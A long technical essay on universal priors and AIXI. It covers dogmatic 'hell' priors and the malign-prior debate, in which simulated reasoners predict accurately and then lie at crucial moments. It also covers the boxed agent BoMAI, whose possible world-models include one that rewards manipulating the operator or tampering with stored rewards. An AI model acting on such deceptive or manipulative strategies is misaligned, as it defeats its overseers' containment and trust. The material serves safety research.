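The dogmatic prior is harder to dismiss. Choose any computable policy $\pi$, any universal mixture $\xi$ and a small number $\varepsilon$. Leike and Hutter define a world-model $\nu$ that predicts exactly what $\xi$ predicts for as long as the agent follows $\pi$. After the first deviation, $\nu$ gives a reward of 0 forever, which they call hell. The new prior is

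$$\xi' = \tfrac12\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi.$$

It is still universal, because every model in $\xi$ keeps a positive weight. An agent with this prior reasons as follows.

1. While it follows $\pi$, $\nu$ and $\xi$ give every percept the same probability. Bayes' rule leaves their ratio at $1 : \varepsilon$, so their shares of the belief stay at $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ and $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$.
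2. Continuing with $\pi$ has the same value under both, $V^\pi_\xi(h)$.
3. Any other action is worth 0 under $\nu$ and at most 1 under $\xi$. Its value under the whole prior is at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, which is less than $\varepsilon$.

So AIXI follows $\pi$ whenever it expects more than $\varepsilon$ from doing so. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, a deviation is worth at most 0.0099. If $\pi$ never pulls the original lever and collects 0.5 at each step, AIXI will never pull it either, even if $\xi$ alone would make it certain that pulling pays 1 forever. Caring more about the future would have led the impatient agent in the first lever example to pull, but it makes no difference here.

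The agent could refute $\nu$ only by deviating, and its belief in $\nu$ is its reason not to deviate. After a million uneventful steps, that belief is still at its initial 99%.

Leike and Hutter calculate that the new reference machine can run programs for the old one by adding $\lceil-\log_2\varepsilon\rceil$ bits to them, which is seven bits for $\varepsilon = 0.01$. For a pure predictor, seven extra bits raise the bound on mistakes by only seven and the bound on total squared error by 4.9. For an agent, the same seven bits can determine every action, so AIXI has no counterpart to the invariance theorem. In the lever example even two bits are enough, because with $\varepsilon = 0.25$ a deviation is worth at most 0.2, well below 0.5.

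The amount of bias the reference machine needs depends on the policy. A bias of seven bits keeps AIXI on a policy only while AIXI expects a value above 0.01 from that policy. Holding AIXI to a policy that it expects to be nearly worthless requires a smaller $\varepsilon$ and a more biased machine. For an expected value of $2^{-100}$, the bias must exceed 100 bits. Making an agent self-destructive therefore takes a heavily biased machine, though a slight bias can make it complacent.

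### Where the threat of hell fails

Leike and Hutter give examples from simpler tasks. In one, an agent earns a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and $\pi$ gets only every third bit right. With the dogmatic prior for $\pi$, AIXI earns a third of the possible reward, less than it would get by guessing. In a bandit problem, a repeated choice between slot machines with fixed odds, AIXI can get stuck on any machine that pays something.

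An agent that cares only about the next reward is one exception, and does succeed at predicting bits. When $\pi$ is about to make a prediction that the agent is almost sure is wrong, following $\pi$ has almost no expected reward on that step, so the agent deviates. Hell does not follow, and this refutes $\nu$. A more patient agent would have stayed with $\pi$ for the reward from $\pi$'s later correct predictions.

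Another exception is the class of ergodic Markov decision processes. In a Markov decision process, the next percept depends only on the current state and action, and in an ergodic one the agent can always get back to any state. Hell is not in this class, so a prior over the class gives it no weight. If the agent also looks further and further ahead as it ages, the Bayes-optimal policy is strongly asymptotically optimal. This avoids the problem, but it assumes that no mistake is permanent, and universal agents were meant to work without that assumption.

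Nor does a dogmatic agent fail to learn altogether, since its on-policy predictions still converge.

### What this does to scores

An agent's score on the universal intelligence measure is its value in a universal mixture, so a bad mixture can distort the score too. Leike and Hutter prove three results of this kind.

With some priors, AIXI can score close to the minimum. An agent that minimises reward has the lowest possible score, and a lookup table of its actions for the first $k$ steps scores almost as low. Because the table is computable, there is a dogmatic prior that makes AIXI follow it for those $k$ steps. This AIXI is optimal under its own prior but close to the worst possible agent on the original measure.

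One can also leave AIXI unchanged and choose the measure so that AIXI scores badly. Suppose an environment with weight $1-\varepsilon$ sends AIXI to hell for its first action but gives a reward of 1 forever after any other first action. AIXI then scores at most $\varepsilon$, and any agent that starts differently scores at least $1-\varepsilon$. Hibbard's machine built around chess works similarly. Leike and Hutter add that the scores under such a measure need not form a continuous range. If a heaven-or-hell environment has a weight of 0.999, no policy scores between 0.001 and 0.999.

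Finally, with a suitable dogmatic prior in the measure, any computable policy can score within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum, including one that does nothing. This happens because the reference machine makes every other policy do badly, so the maximum itself may be far below 1.

A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This definition does not use these weights, but it cannot distinguish between policies. Hutter had proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, and Leike and Hutter later proved that every policy is. If another policy does better than $\pi$ in some environment, the two must choose different actions after some history. A second environment can replay that history, then give reward 1 forever if the next action is the one $\pi$ chooses and 0 forever otherwise. The other policy does worse there, so it does not dominate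 $\pi$. This second environment stores only one finite history and one action, so it is computable even when $\pi$ is not, and a finite-state machine can implement it.

Leike and Hutter concluded that AIXI is a theory of intelligence relative to a reference machine. *From AGI to ASI* still presents the score as a formal measure of intelligence with AIXI as its upper bound, and identifies the incomputability of both as the main difficulty. The upper bound is correct by definition, but even if every score could be calculated exactly, someone would still have to choose the reference machine.

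### Exploration and its price

Extra exploration makes Lattimore's agent BayesExp weakly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, whichever reference machine defines its universal prior. The agent estimates how much information its best experiment would yield. If the estimate exceeds a threshold that slowly falls to zero, the agent explores for a full planning horizon. Otherwise, it acts as AIXI would.

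The dogmatic prior shows a drawback of this guarantee. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the agent is 99% sure that a deviation leads to hell. Even if one deviation would settle the question, the expected information gain about it is only about 0.08 bits. Once the threshold has fallen far enough, BayesExp deviates anyway, while still 99% sure that it will end up in hell. As Leike and Hutter say, it must take exploratory actions that it believes are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

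Thompson sampling explores without a threshold. The agent draws one world-model at random from its posterior, acts optimally for that model for a planning horizon, then draws again. Under the same dogmatic prior, it draws a model other than $\nu$ about once in 101 draws, which eventually leads it to pull the lever. If nothing terrible happens, $\nu$ is refuted. Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* proves that the expected value of Thompson sampling approaches the optimum in any countable class of environments. The proof that total loss grows more slowly than time also assumes that the agent can recover from its mistakes.

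If hell is real, both agents eventually enter it and never recover, yet they still meet the asymptotic standards. The guarantees are therefore reassuring only where mistakes are reversible. Some later designs leave the decision to explore to a human mentor. The guarantees also set no deadline, so an agent that tests its dogma after a trillion steps satisfies them as well as one that tests it after ten.

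### The search for a natural machine

If exploration is too dangerous, one could try to choose a reference machine without such biases. Markus Müller made the most ambitious attempt in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (2010), which starts from the idea that an unnatural machine should be hard to emulate. A universal machine fed random bits will sooner or later emulate another machine, with a probability that depends on the length of the compiler needed. This defines a random walk over machines. Each machine is weighted by the share of time the walk spends there in the long run, so nobody has to choose a machine first. For example, if there were only two machines, and $A$ switched to $B$ with probability $2^{-10}$ while $B$ switched to $A$ with probability $2^{-2}$, $A$ would get 256 times the weight of $B$.

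The walk has no such long-run distribution when it includes all universal machines. If the same computable relabelling of output strings is applied to every machine, the relabelled $A$ can emulate the relabelled $B$ with the same compiler that $A$ used to emulate $B$. Compiler lengths therefore cannot distinguish a machine from its relabelled versions, and all these machines must have the same weight. There are infinitely many of them, so the weights cannot sum to 1. Leike and Hutter call the attempt remarkable but unsuccessful. The symmetry suggests that nothing about how machines emulate one another can single out a natural machine.

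A more modest proposal is to fix a plausible machine $U$ and accept another machine $U'$ only if each has a short compiler for the other. Leike and Hutter give upper bounds for both of their bad machines:

| Prior | Bits to run $U'$ on $U$ | Bits to run $U$ on $U'$ |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | $K(U) + K(m)$ + constant | $m$ |
| Dogmatic | $K(U) + K(\pi) + K(\varepsilon)$ + constant | $\lceil-\log_2\varepsilon\rceil$ |

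For a lifetime of a million steps, the indifference machine needs a million bits in the last column, so this test should exclude it. The dogmatic machine passes easily because it needs seven bits in one direction and little more than a description of the policy in the other, and that description is tiny for "do nothing". The proposal also requires someone to choose $U$.

Legg and Hutter suggested limiting the reference machine's states and symbols, which excludes machines with a large built-in table. However, choosing the universal machine with the fewest states does not settle the matter. Shannon showed in 1956 that a universal machine needs only two states if it has enough symbols, so the ranking depends on how one trades states for symbols. Even with the number of symbols fixed, there are many ties, since two-symbol machines with 20 states have about $2^{256}$ different tables. Ebtekar,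 Hutter and Sutherland (2026) note in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* that specifying a machine with $k$ states takes on the order of $k\log k$ bits. Counting states is thus a coarse measure of description length in a notation already chosen. A small table does not guarantee unbiased programs either, because even a two-bit preference can keep an agent from the lever.

### Neth's dilemma

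Sven Neth argued in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2023) that two standard defences of Solomonoff's theory are incompatible. Defenders say that pure prediction does not require a natural reference machine, because priors based on different machines converge as data accumulate. They also say that the prior can be approximated computably, even though it is itself uncomputable. Neth's objection is that computable approximations to different priors need not converge, so anyone who uses an approximation loses the reason for thinking that the choice of machine will stop mattering.

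Sterkenburg derives a similar dilemma from the need to stop calculating. An approximation keeps improving indefinitely, but a prediction has to be ready before the next observation arrives, so there must be some way to determine when the current estimate is good enough. If a computable rule determines this, the resulting predictor is itself computable and loses its universal guarantee. Without such a rule, it is hard to say in what sense the ideal is attainable.

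Ebtekar and colleagues describe an approximation that keeps part of the guarantee. It runs all programs in parallel and gives each program prefix of $n$ bits a fraction $2^{-n}$ of the computing time. The approximation competes with every short, fast predictor, but the slowdown is exponential in the predictor's length, about a millionfold for 20 bits. On patterns that such predictors can learn, the predictions of approximations built on different machines should still converge. So the dilemma applies in full only to patterns that take very long to compute, though for an agent with limited time these may include many of the patterns that matter.

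### Mixing machines or agreeing on one

Mixing over all reference machines still requires choosing a weight for each machine, but data can then adjust those weights. Young proves that, over a dataset of any size, the mixture's log loss exceeds that of a machine with initial weight $w$ by at most $-\log_2 w$ bits. In this sense, training on a dataset is a way of learning a better machine.

This helps a predictor but not a dogmatic agent. While the agent follows $\pi$, the dogmatic mixture with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ gives every history exactly 0.505 times the probability that the ordinary mixture gives it. Because this factor is the same for histories of any length, more data cannot shift weight from one machine to the other.

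Changing machines after training can also increase prediction error substantially. Li and Teng consider a predictor trained to within $\eta$ bits of one machine's mixture and then tested on environments drawn from another machine's prior. If no environment's complexity differs by more than $c$ bits between the two machines, the extra squared error is at most of the order of $c + 4^c\eta$. For $\eta = 0.001$, the second term is about 1,000 when $c = 10$ and about $10^{57}$ when $c = 100$. This bound grows exponentially in $c$, whereas the bound for the exact mixture grows only in proportion to the length of the compiler. These are upper bounds, and typical losses may be far smaller.

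Some authors respond by making only claims that are true for every machine. *Realism about the external world* (2026) defines the predictions of its theory as those that do not change with the universal machine, such as the prediction that, after a long enough run of 1s, the probability of another 1 approaches certainty. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves, for every machine, that an agent with a Solomonoff prior over its own policy and its surroundings treats each as informative about the other. Making only such claims is a sound rule for theorists, but it gives an agent little guidance, because which action it should take now can depend on the machine.

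Ebtekar and colleagues suggest settling the matter by convention. People could agree on a simple reference machine as a Schelling point, a choice that stands out enough for everyone to expect everyone else to make it. Whatever an observer already knows, including other programming languages, goes on an extra tape $q$ that every program can read. A program written for another machine then needs only the address of an interpreter on the tape, which among a thousand stored interpreters is roughly 10 bits, in place of the interpreter itself. Let $M^q$ be Solomonoff's prior with access to the tape. Its log loss on data $x$ exceeds that of any rival predictor with code $p$ by at most

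$$\log_2\frac{M^{p,q}(x)}{M^q(x)}$$

plus a constant. The fraction measures how much better $M$ would predict the data if it could read the rival's code as well as the tape. A rival can therefore win by a wide margin only if its code contains information about the data that the tape lacks. Ebtekar and colleagues also prove that no short program can be relied on to produce such code from the tape, even with the help of random bits.

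This is the most convincing of the proposals for choosing a machine for prediction, because it replaces the search for one natural machine with an account of what observers have at hand. It does not extend to actions, because its bound concerns log loss, which lets a predictor hedge. Ebtekar and colleagues show that the bound fails for predictors that must commit to 0 or 1. If an adversary always supplies the bit to which the mixture assigns the lower probability, every committed prediction is wrong, while at least one of "always 0" and "always 1" is right at least half the time.

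An agent at the lever also has to commit to a choice. Its tape might record that a thousand other people pulled such levers and came to no harm. Those records would refute any model in which pulling is bad for everyone, but not a model in which pulling sends only this agent to hell. On a plain reference machine, that model should be about as long as one in which pulling gives this agent a reward of 1 forever. The two models' effects on the agent's choice might therefore roughly cancel out, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

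## Short programs that contain reasoners, 2016 to 2026

Leike and Hutter's bad priors require someone to build a biased reference machine. In 2016, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued in a blog post, *What does the universal prior actually look like?*, that an ordinary machine might cause similar problems. Some short programs simulate universes, and intelligent beings may evolve in them. If those beings work out that someone elsewhere relies on a universal prior, they have a reason to make their universe output good predictions for a while and then a bad one. Christiano's followers call such a prior malign, meaning that beings with their own goals control part of its predictions.

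### From a simple universe to a false prediction

In Christiano's example, an AI predicts the bits from a camera, and people base important decisions on its predictions. The intended model simulates physics and reads off what the camera records. Its rival comes about as follows:

1. A few bits specify a universe with simple laws. Christiano guessed that Turing machines with two to four states can probably run universes rich enough for life. A two-symbol machine with four states has a table of about 35 bits.
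2. The prior charges nothing for running time, so the universe can run until life evolves. Some of its inhabitants pursue goals and come to control much of it. Christiano calls them consequentialists; "reasoners" will do here.
3. The reasoners discover that their universe has simple laws, and infer that it has a relatively large weight in some universal priors.
4. They look for places from which a short program would be likely to read its output, such as one cell of a cellular automaton sampled at regular intervals, and take control of them.
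5. They estimate which data people in other universes feed to such priors when making important decisions, and write those data in the chosen places.
6. Having predicted accurately until then, they write something false at a moment when it serves their goals.

Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020), which restates the argument, argues that an accurate predictor that later lies need not have a longer program than one that never lies. The program specifies only a universe and a place in it to read from. The lie follows from the goals of whoever evolves in that universe, so no line of the program has to contain it.

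The shortest program for our data may work by simulating another universe that contains reasoners. Xu compares this with an awkward version of Python in which every letter of a command must be written ten times in a row. The shortest way to write most programs in that version is to call the one command that runs ordinary Python, which bypasses any safety features the awkward version had.

### The costs in bits

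Between two models that have predicted equally well, only the difference in length matters.

| Cost | Intended model | Model with reasoners |
|---|---|---|
| Laws and starting conditions | $L$, for our universe | $L'$, for theirs |
| Reading the output | $c$, to find this camera and decode its signal | $o$, to read a place they control |
| Motive | none | $d$, because only some civilisations try |
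| Choice of data | included in $c$ | $\log_2 T$, if they imitate $T$ data streams equally often |

The reasoners' advantage is therefore

$$(L + c) - (L' + o + d + \log_2 T).$$

If one civilisation in a thousand tries, $d$ is about 10 bits.

Most of the argument depends on $c$ being large. The intended model cannot avoid these extra bits by describing Earth directly. A person's senses take in perhaps $10^{16}$ bits in 80 years, while Earth has about $10^{51}$ electrons, so a list of their states would be far longer than the data it is meant to explain. The intended model therefore has to start from simple laws and then specify one camera's location among all the places in the universe.

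The reasoners can ignore the insides of stars and consider only data that someone uses for a decision. If one data stream in $10^{15}$ matters, this saves them about 50 bits. They can also focus on users whose reference machine gives the reasoners' own universe a short description, since they have little influence over anyone else. Christiano calls this the anthropic update. Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses a suitable machine, which saves 20 to 30 bits. He also guesses that one decision in a thousand is important, which saves 10 more. A saving of 40 bits multiplies a model's weight by about a trillion.

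Xu also estimates the length of a complete program. The Game of Life, a simple cellular automaton, takes 6 bytes in one very compact language. Xu adds 8 bytes for a starting pattern in an 8-by-8 box and 2 for a rule that reads one cell at intervals. The total is 16 bytes, which Xu widens to a range of 10 to 1,000. The observations of someone making an important decision with a universal prior would contain at least a million bytes of information.

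That comparison makes the reasoners look stronger than they are. Their program must also reproduce the million bytes, either by storing them or by simulating a universe that produces them, and the intended model can compress them in the same way. No one has shown that a pattern in an 8-by-8 box can lead to intelligent life, either.

### Accurate until it matters

The guarantees in the limit still hold, because dominance bounds the mixture's total loss. In *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (2019), a discussion Michael Cohen opened to collect criticism of a proposed agent, Christiano himself pointed out that a rival loses weight whenever its prediction differs from the intended model's and is wrong. It can therefore mislead the agent only finitely many times.

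But the cap limits errors but not their consequences. Suppose a deterministic model with reasoners starts with 1,000 times the weight of the intended model. It predicts perfectly for ten years, keeps that advantage, and then makes one false prediction, to which the mixture assigns 99.9% probability. The error refutes the model and adds about 10 bits to the mixture's loss. If the intended model takes several hundred bits to describe, the cap allows many such errors, and one may be enough to cause a disaster.

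Another model with reasoners can then replace the refuted one. Wei Dai, a cryptographer who took part in the 2019 discussion, later suggested that the reasoners could end a simulation after intervening in it and start a new one that matches real history up to the present. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), Cole Wyeth replies that the description of each such model must include the moment of intervention. Few moments have short descriptions, so dangerous moments eventually become rare. Wyeth concedes that such models could still influence predictions for many years, especially around important decisions. The same pattern made an agent doubt the lever at simple step numbers, but here a moment whose step number looks random might still have a short description, such as "the first time the agent controls a power grid".

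The agent never tests a model's predictions about actions it does not take. If a model with reasoners predicts that a single pull of the lever would bring zero reward forever, it has the same effect as the dogmatic prior, and no one has to tamper with the machine. In the comments on his post, Wyeth notes that threats may therefore stay credible longer than promises, because an agent that accepts a promise finds out whether it was kept, while an agent that gives in to a threat never learns whether it would have been carried out.

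Cohen guessed that a tenth of the belief, or even a fiftieth, might be enough for the reasoners to take over the world through a Bayes mixture. But with rewards between 0 and 1, models that hold a fiftieth of the belief can change the estimated value of any policy by at most 0.02, so they can change the agent's choice only when the options have nearly equal value under the other models.

Cohen's agent used only the maximum a posteriori (MAP) world-model, so reasoners in different models could not combine their weights. Christiano answered in *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* that picking the MAP model is much like drawing one at random, because one model happens to compress slightly better than the rest. A MAP agent is therefore fairly safe from reasoners whose models hold a small share of the posterior probability. If their models hold most of it, one of them is probably the most probable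 model and makes all the agent's predictions.

### Simulated aliens and fast physics

Cohen's agent was to work in a sealed room with a human operator, and its prior penalised slow models. Dai objected that an exact model of the operator would rank low for a long time, because simulating a quantum system exactly on an ordinary Turing machine is believed to take exponential time. A model containing an alien superintelligence that predicted the operator by faster methods might rank first, and at some point the superintelligence would make the agent say something that manipulated the operator. Cohen had offered prizes for good comments and gave Dai's the largest, $120.

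Cohen replied by comparing two programs. Algorithm A is the fast method the aliens would use to predict the operator. Algorithm B simulates aliens who decide to use A, runs A, and later makes deliberately false predictions. B does everything A does and more, so it is slower and should lose to A. Dai answered that B might still be shorter. The shortest program for getting a robot off a planet without technology and on to another star is probably a general intelligence that solves problems as they arise, since a list of all the solutions would be much longer. Similarly, a fast model of a human may take more bits to write down than a being with a reason to invent that model.

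Christiano put this in terms of two description lengths. Suppose the laws of physics take $n$ bits to write down and a fast approximation, with all its shortcuts, takes $N$ bits, where $N$ is much larger. Reasoners who discover the laws take about $n$ bits to specify, and they can then work out the approximation for themselves.

Cohen accepted that a short program could do such research, but thought a program that does science and never lies should be shorter than one that does science and then lies. Christiano doubted that any short program could do the research without being or producing a reasoner with goals. They could not settle the disagreement because Cohen had no fully specified example of a harmless research program, and Christiano had no proof that none exists.

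### Writing on a tape nobody can see

In 2021 Cohen disputed the fourth step. He considered Turing machines with a read-only input tape, several work tapes and a write-only output tape. The reasoners exist on the work tapes, where nothing depends on what the machine prints. They may learn everything about their own physics and still have no evidence about the output instructions. For every machine that prints 1 in some situation, there is an equally likely machine that prints 0 in the same situation.

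A machine with ten states, two work tapes and one input tape, all binary, has 80 output instructions. Each can print 0, print 1 or do nothing, which gives $3^{80}$ combinations, or about 127 bits of uncertainty that no amount of intelligence can reduce. Cohen concluded that reasoners could not practically steer the output and would spend their resources on something else.

Christiano replied that the intended model has the same problem. Most output rules print nonsense, and only a tiny fraction read one particular camera. To do better than the camera, the reasoners need their signals to match a larger fraction of the rules, and they can send many signals at once. If their physics were the Game of Life, they could write the data into a single cell at every tick. A rule that reads this cell should be much simpler than one that reads the magnetisation of a moving hard disk. This seems to answer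 the symmetry argument well. That argument shows that the reasoners cannot know how the output works, but not that they do worse than the camera.

The two also disagreed about half-hearted attempts. Christiano observed that a civilisation with a 1% chance of trying loses only 7 bits. Cohen compared this to buying $100 shoes with a 1% probability, which lowers the expected cost and the expected benefit equally. But influence is not proportional to weight. Reasoners with 1,000 times the weight of the intended model control 99.9% of the prediction, and if they halve their effort they still control 99.8%.

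Cohen then estimated the reasoners' costs, and compared them with a program that picks out important data directly, without simulating anyone who might lie:

| What the program needs | Best guess, bits | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoners evolve | 18 | 10–50 |
| The program has printed nothing before they act | 18 | 10–30 |
| They guess correctly how to control its output | 40 | 18–150 |
| They decide to imitate other people's data | 15 | 8–35 |
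| They decide to lie at some point | 5 | 1–12 |
| **Total with reasoners** | **96** | |
| **Direct program** | **30** | 18–100 |

A difference of 66 bits would give the direct program about $10^{20}$ times the weight. Cohen later lowered the 40 to 25, which still leaves 51 bits. Christiano objected that assigning 20 bits to the two decisions implies that only one civilisation in a million tries. He also thought that any program able to search universes for important data could more easily search for signals built to be found. Cohen's first impression was that these two searches differed by no more than 8 to 15 bits. The ranges in the table are too wide to establish which program is shorter.

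### Motive and means

The reasoners also need a motive. Nobody runs all the programs in a universal prior. People who use the prior can at most reason about what the programs would print, so the reasoners must care about influencing people who only think about them. Christiano conceded that the argument fails if no civilisation cares about this. Simulating other universes also takes computing power that the reasoners could use for other goals. Xu calls the size of this burden an empirical question and suggests that the reasoners might spread it over the many universes they hope to influence.

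Civilisations with opposite goals might cancel each other out. Xu answers that weights halve with every additional bit, so one simple civilisation may outweigh all the others. A hundred equally simple civilisations could each agree to act with a probability of 1%.

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist raised a different doubt in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024). The argument depends on a gap between the power needed to use the prior and the power needed to understand it well enough to control it. If the two are equal, reasoners inside one program cannot foresee what someone running all the programs will conclude. One reply was that such gaps are common, because algorithms for the same problem differ enormously in efficiency. That is true of computable problems, but an exact universal prior is uncomputable, so the reasoners can only approximate it. A rough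 idea of which programs are short may still be all they need.

### A predictor that does not expect to be a machine

Wyeth had rejected Christiano's argument because he considered Solomonoff's prior the correct way to reason, so if it gives serious weight to the possibility that we are in a simulation, we should too. He partly changed his mind in 2025 because the prior does not include our knowledge that the predictor is a physical object in the world it predicts. The prior does not favour data from a robot's camera over data from inside a star. The intended model therefore needs extra bits to specify the camera, while the reasoners avoid most of these bits because they care only about decision-makers.

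The question is then whether specifying the laws of the reasoners' universe takes more bits than locating one predictor in ours. Dai argued that the two bit counts could be nearly equal. In his example, the reasoners' universe has the same laws as ours and contains a trillion physical reconstructions of our planet. Specifying the real planet or any one copy then requires the same laws, some starting conditions and a pointer to the right place. Dai assumed that each copy would have about as much prior weight as the original, so the copies together would far outweigh it.

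However many copies a universe contains, together they cannot weigh more than the universe itself, because the pointers to different copies form a prefix-free set and so satisfy Kraft's inequality. Wyeth likewise says, in reply to a reader, that a trillion simulations do not get a trillion times the weight of one.

Wyeth also says that the reasoners' universe must have simple laws, that life must evolve there fairly early, and that its inhabitants must have vast computing power and care a great deal about other universes. He finds no obvious logical flaw in the argument but guesses that the prior is probably not malign in practice. LessWrong's *Malign Prior Arguments*, an index of the debate last edited in February 2026, has no entry later than Wyeth's.

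If Wyeth's diagnosis is right, one remedy is a predictor that accounts for being part of the world. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* suggests a variant of Solomonoff's theory that itself makes the anthropic update, which would remove one of the reasoners' advantages. Xu suggests choosing the reference machine using some very precise historical detail, so that reasoners would have to simulate that history exactly to learn which prior was used.

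David Matolcsi (2024) argues in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* that the case for malignity does not depend on Solomonoff's theory. A reviewer writing under Xu's article agrees and lists three sufficient conditions: a preference for simple explanations, hypotheses that refer directly to the agent's own inputs, and the ability to reason about which civilisations simple universes produce. The second condition corresponds to the omission that troubled Wyeth.

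### Weighting by length, states or computation

The reasoners benefit most from description-length weights, because evolution, research and the simulation of other universes add nothing to a program's length. Even an enormous waiting time can have a short description.

Using a state-count prior instead of a description-length prior changes little. Cohen's 2021 reply already assumed a state-count prior, which gives each number of states a share of the weight and divides that share equally among the machines of that size. A machine with few states can still run for an immense time, and both models lose weight for the extra states that read their output. However, equal division makes the output instructions independent of the physics, so Cohen's reasoners have no basis for guessing where the machine reads. With description-length weights, a program can reuse its own parts, for example by printing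 whichever cell it has just updated, so the reasoners can guess better.

A penalty on computation does more to exclude the reasoners, because their universe has to run for a very long time before it prints anything useful. Christiano agreed in *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* that a steep enough penalty would exclude them, but how steep it must be depends on how much computation our physics needs. The penalty also applies to the intended model. Dai pointed out that if it is mild enough for an exact simulation of quantum physics to rank first within a reasonable time, it hardly distinguishes Algorithm A from Algorithm B, and the choice between them again depends on program length.

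## A boxed agent's first prior and the precomputation objection, early 2019

In 2019, Cohen, Dai and Christiano argued about BoMAI ("boxed myopic artificial intelligence"), a sealed agent that Cohen designed with Badri Vellambi and Marcus Hutter. Its designers wanted an agent that learns about as well as AIXI but has no motive to seek power. An agent that maximises reward over an unlimited future gains from controlling whatever supplies the reward and from stopping anyone who might interfere. BoMAI shares a sealed room with a human operator and maximises only the reward it receives before the operator leaves.

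The agent's life is divided into episodes with a fixed number of steps. At each step the agent shows a message on a screen, and the operator enters an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The operator can open the door at any time, but this ends the episode, and the reward for every remaining step is 0. The agent's messages cannot affect anything outside the room until the door opens, and by then it has collected all the reward it cares about. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), the May version of the paper, includes a plan for the room. The operator sits in a glass box inside two concrete boxes and types by blocking laser beams. Vacuums separate the boxes, and explosives go off if the pressure in either vacuum rises.

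BoMAI leaves exploration to a human. Cohen's reason was that an agent exploring out of curiosity would have to try killing everyone in case that led to high reward. At the start of each episode, BoMAI estimates how much it would learn if a human explorer chose all the actions, and the higher the estimate, the more likely it is to let the human act. Otherwise, it plans with its MAP world-model.

Cohen at first called an agent "benign" if it had no goals outside the room. Dai objected that such an agent would still manipulate the operator into entering high rewards if it could. The May title uses "unambitious" instead of "benign".

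### Two models of the same reward

Boxing the agent does not help if it is wrong about what its reward is. For example, one world-model, the operator model, simulates the room and outputs the number that the operator enters. Another, the memory model, outputs the number that the computer's memory will hold for that step a year later. The two numbers are the same as long as nobody tampers with the memory.

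Suppose an honest answer would earn a reward of 0.6 at each of ten steps. Another answer would earn only 0.2 a step, but it would persuade the operator to go out and build something that later breaks into the computer and changes every stored reward to 1. Under the operator model, the honest answer is worth 6 and the other is worth 2. Under the memory model, the honest answer is still worth 6, but the other is worth 10. An agent that plans with the memory model therefore has a reason to influence the outside world, even though it cares about only one episode.

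No amount of ordinary experience can separate these models, because the probabilities they assign to each percept are identical. The ratio of their weights therefore stays at its prior value, as it did for *Always* and *Until-10* during the first ten pulls of the lever. A Bayes mixture would include both models, but BoMAI uses only the MAP model, so it plans with whichever of the two has the larger prior weight.

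A commenter in *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* described a related model that also predicts well on-policy. It gives correct rewards for any action the human explorer might choose and 0 for all others, except the one it steers the agent towards. Cohen replied that if the model selects that action for its effects outside the room, its rewards depend on outside events, and the defence against the memory model also applies. Otherwise, the model gives the agent no goals outside the room.

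### Making the memory model slow

That defence is a penalty on computation. The memory model has to simulate a year of the outside world before it can output a single reward. But the operator model must simulate the outside world too, to predict what the operator will know and say in the next episode. The memory model does the same work earlier, which does not by itself make it slower.

The designers therefore added an antechamber where the departing operator receives, with a fixed probability, a drug that erases all memory of the episode. What happens outside depends on whether the operator remembers. The memory model has to output its rewards before this is determined, so it has to predict the outcome. If the prediction is wrong, it has to simulate the year again. The operator model simulates only one future, after the outcome is known.

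*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* estimates that the memory model is slower by 2.5% of the computation needed between episodes, assuming that the operator forgets half of the episodes and that the model can reuse 90% of its misdirected work. The paper describes these assumptions as very cautious.

David Krueger, another commenter, doubted that the work would be wasted, because people imagine the future when they decide what to do, so simulating later events could help predict the operator's behaviour in the room. Cohen accepted that some of the work might be useful. The argument requires only that some of it be useless, which seems a fair assumption, though nobody has proved it.

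### The first prior

A memory model might still have a shorter description than the operator model, so the prior had to weigh description length against time. A world-model in the first version consisted of a Turing machine with description $s$ and a limit of $\ell$ steps per episode. Its weight was proportional to

$$2^{-(1+\varepsilon)K(s)}\,\beta^{\ell},$$

where $\beta$ is a number between 0 and 1. The small positive $\varepsilon$ makes the entropy of the prior finite, and I ignore it in what follows.

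With $\beta = 0.999$, about 693 steps cost as much as one bit of description.

The time penalty depends on the limit per episode, so it does not grow with the agent's age. Evidence accumulates, so a slow but accurate model will eventually overtake a fast but crude one. Dai worried that this made the choice of $\beta$ irrelevant in the long run and gave an endless supply of memory models a chance to win. Cohen answered that the penalty only has to outweigh simplicity among equally accurate models, and never has to outweigh accuracy.

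A single value of $\beta$ can do this for every memory model at once. A memory model's description can be shorter than the operator model's by at most the operator model's full length, which might be 10,000 bits. If the computation between episodes takes $10^{15}$ steps, 2.5% of it is $2.5\times10^{13}$ steps, and at $\beta = 0.999$ those steps give the memory model a penalty of 36 billion bits.

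However, the formula does not penalize the time that the shortest program for $s$ takes to print it. Christiano asked whether this was intended. Cohen said it was, and that $K$ was simply the most familiar choice. Cohen also expected some strange results before the limit, because the program that prints the description would do as much of the calculation as possible in advance.

### A table for a few bits

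Christiano then worked out how strange the results would be. The argument has four steps.

1. Simulating the room and its operator for a whole episode takes at least $10^{15}$ steps, which Christiano considered a conservative figure. With $\beta = 0.999$, the intended model's weight includes the factor $0.999^{10^{15}}$. The natural logarithm of 0.999 is about $-0.001$, so the factor is about $e^{-10^{12}}$, or $2^{-1.44\times10^{12}}$. The intended model pays 1.44 trillion bits for its slowness, as much as for 180 gigabytes of extra program.
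2. Another program contains the same physics. Before the first episode, it calculates the right predictions for the first $N$ episodes, for every possible sequence of actions and observations, and prints the description of a machine with all the answers built into its transition table. This is a precomputed model. During an episode the machine only has to look up its answers.
3. The program for the precomputed model is longer than the one for the intended model by a constant, for the instructions to build the table, plus about $K(N)$ bits for its size.
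4. The intended model therefore wins only when the extra description costs more than 1.44 trillion bits. Christiano put this at $N > BB(10^{12})$.

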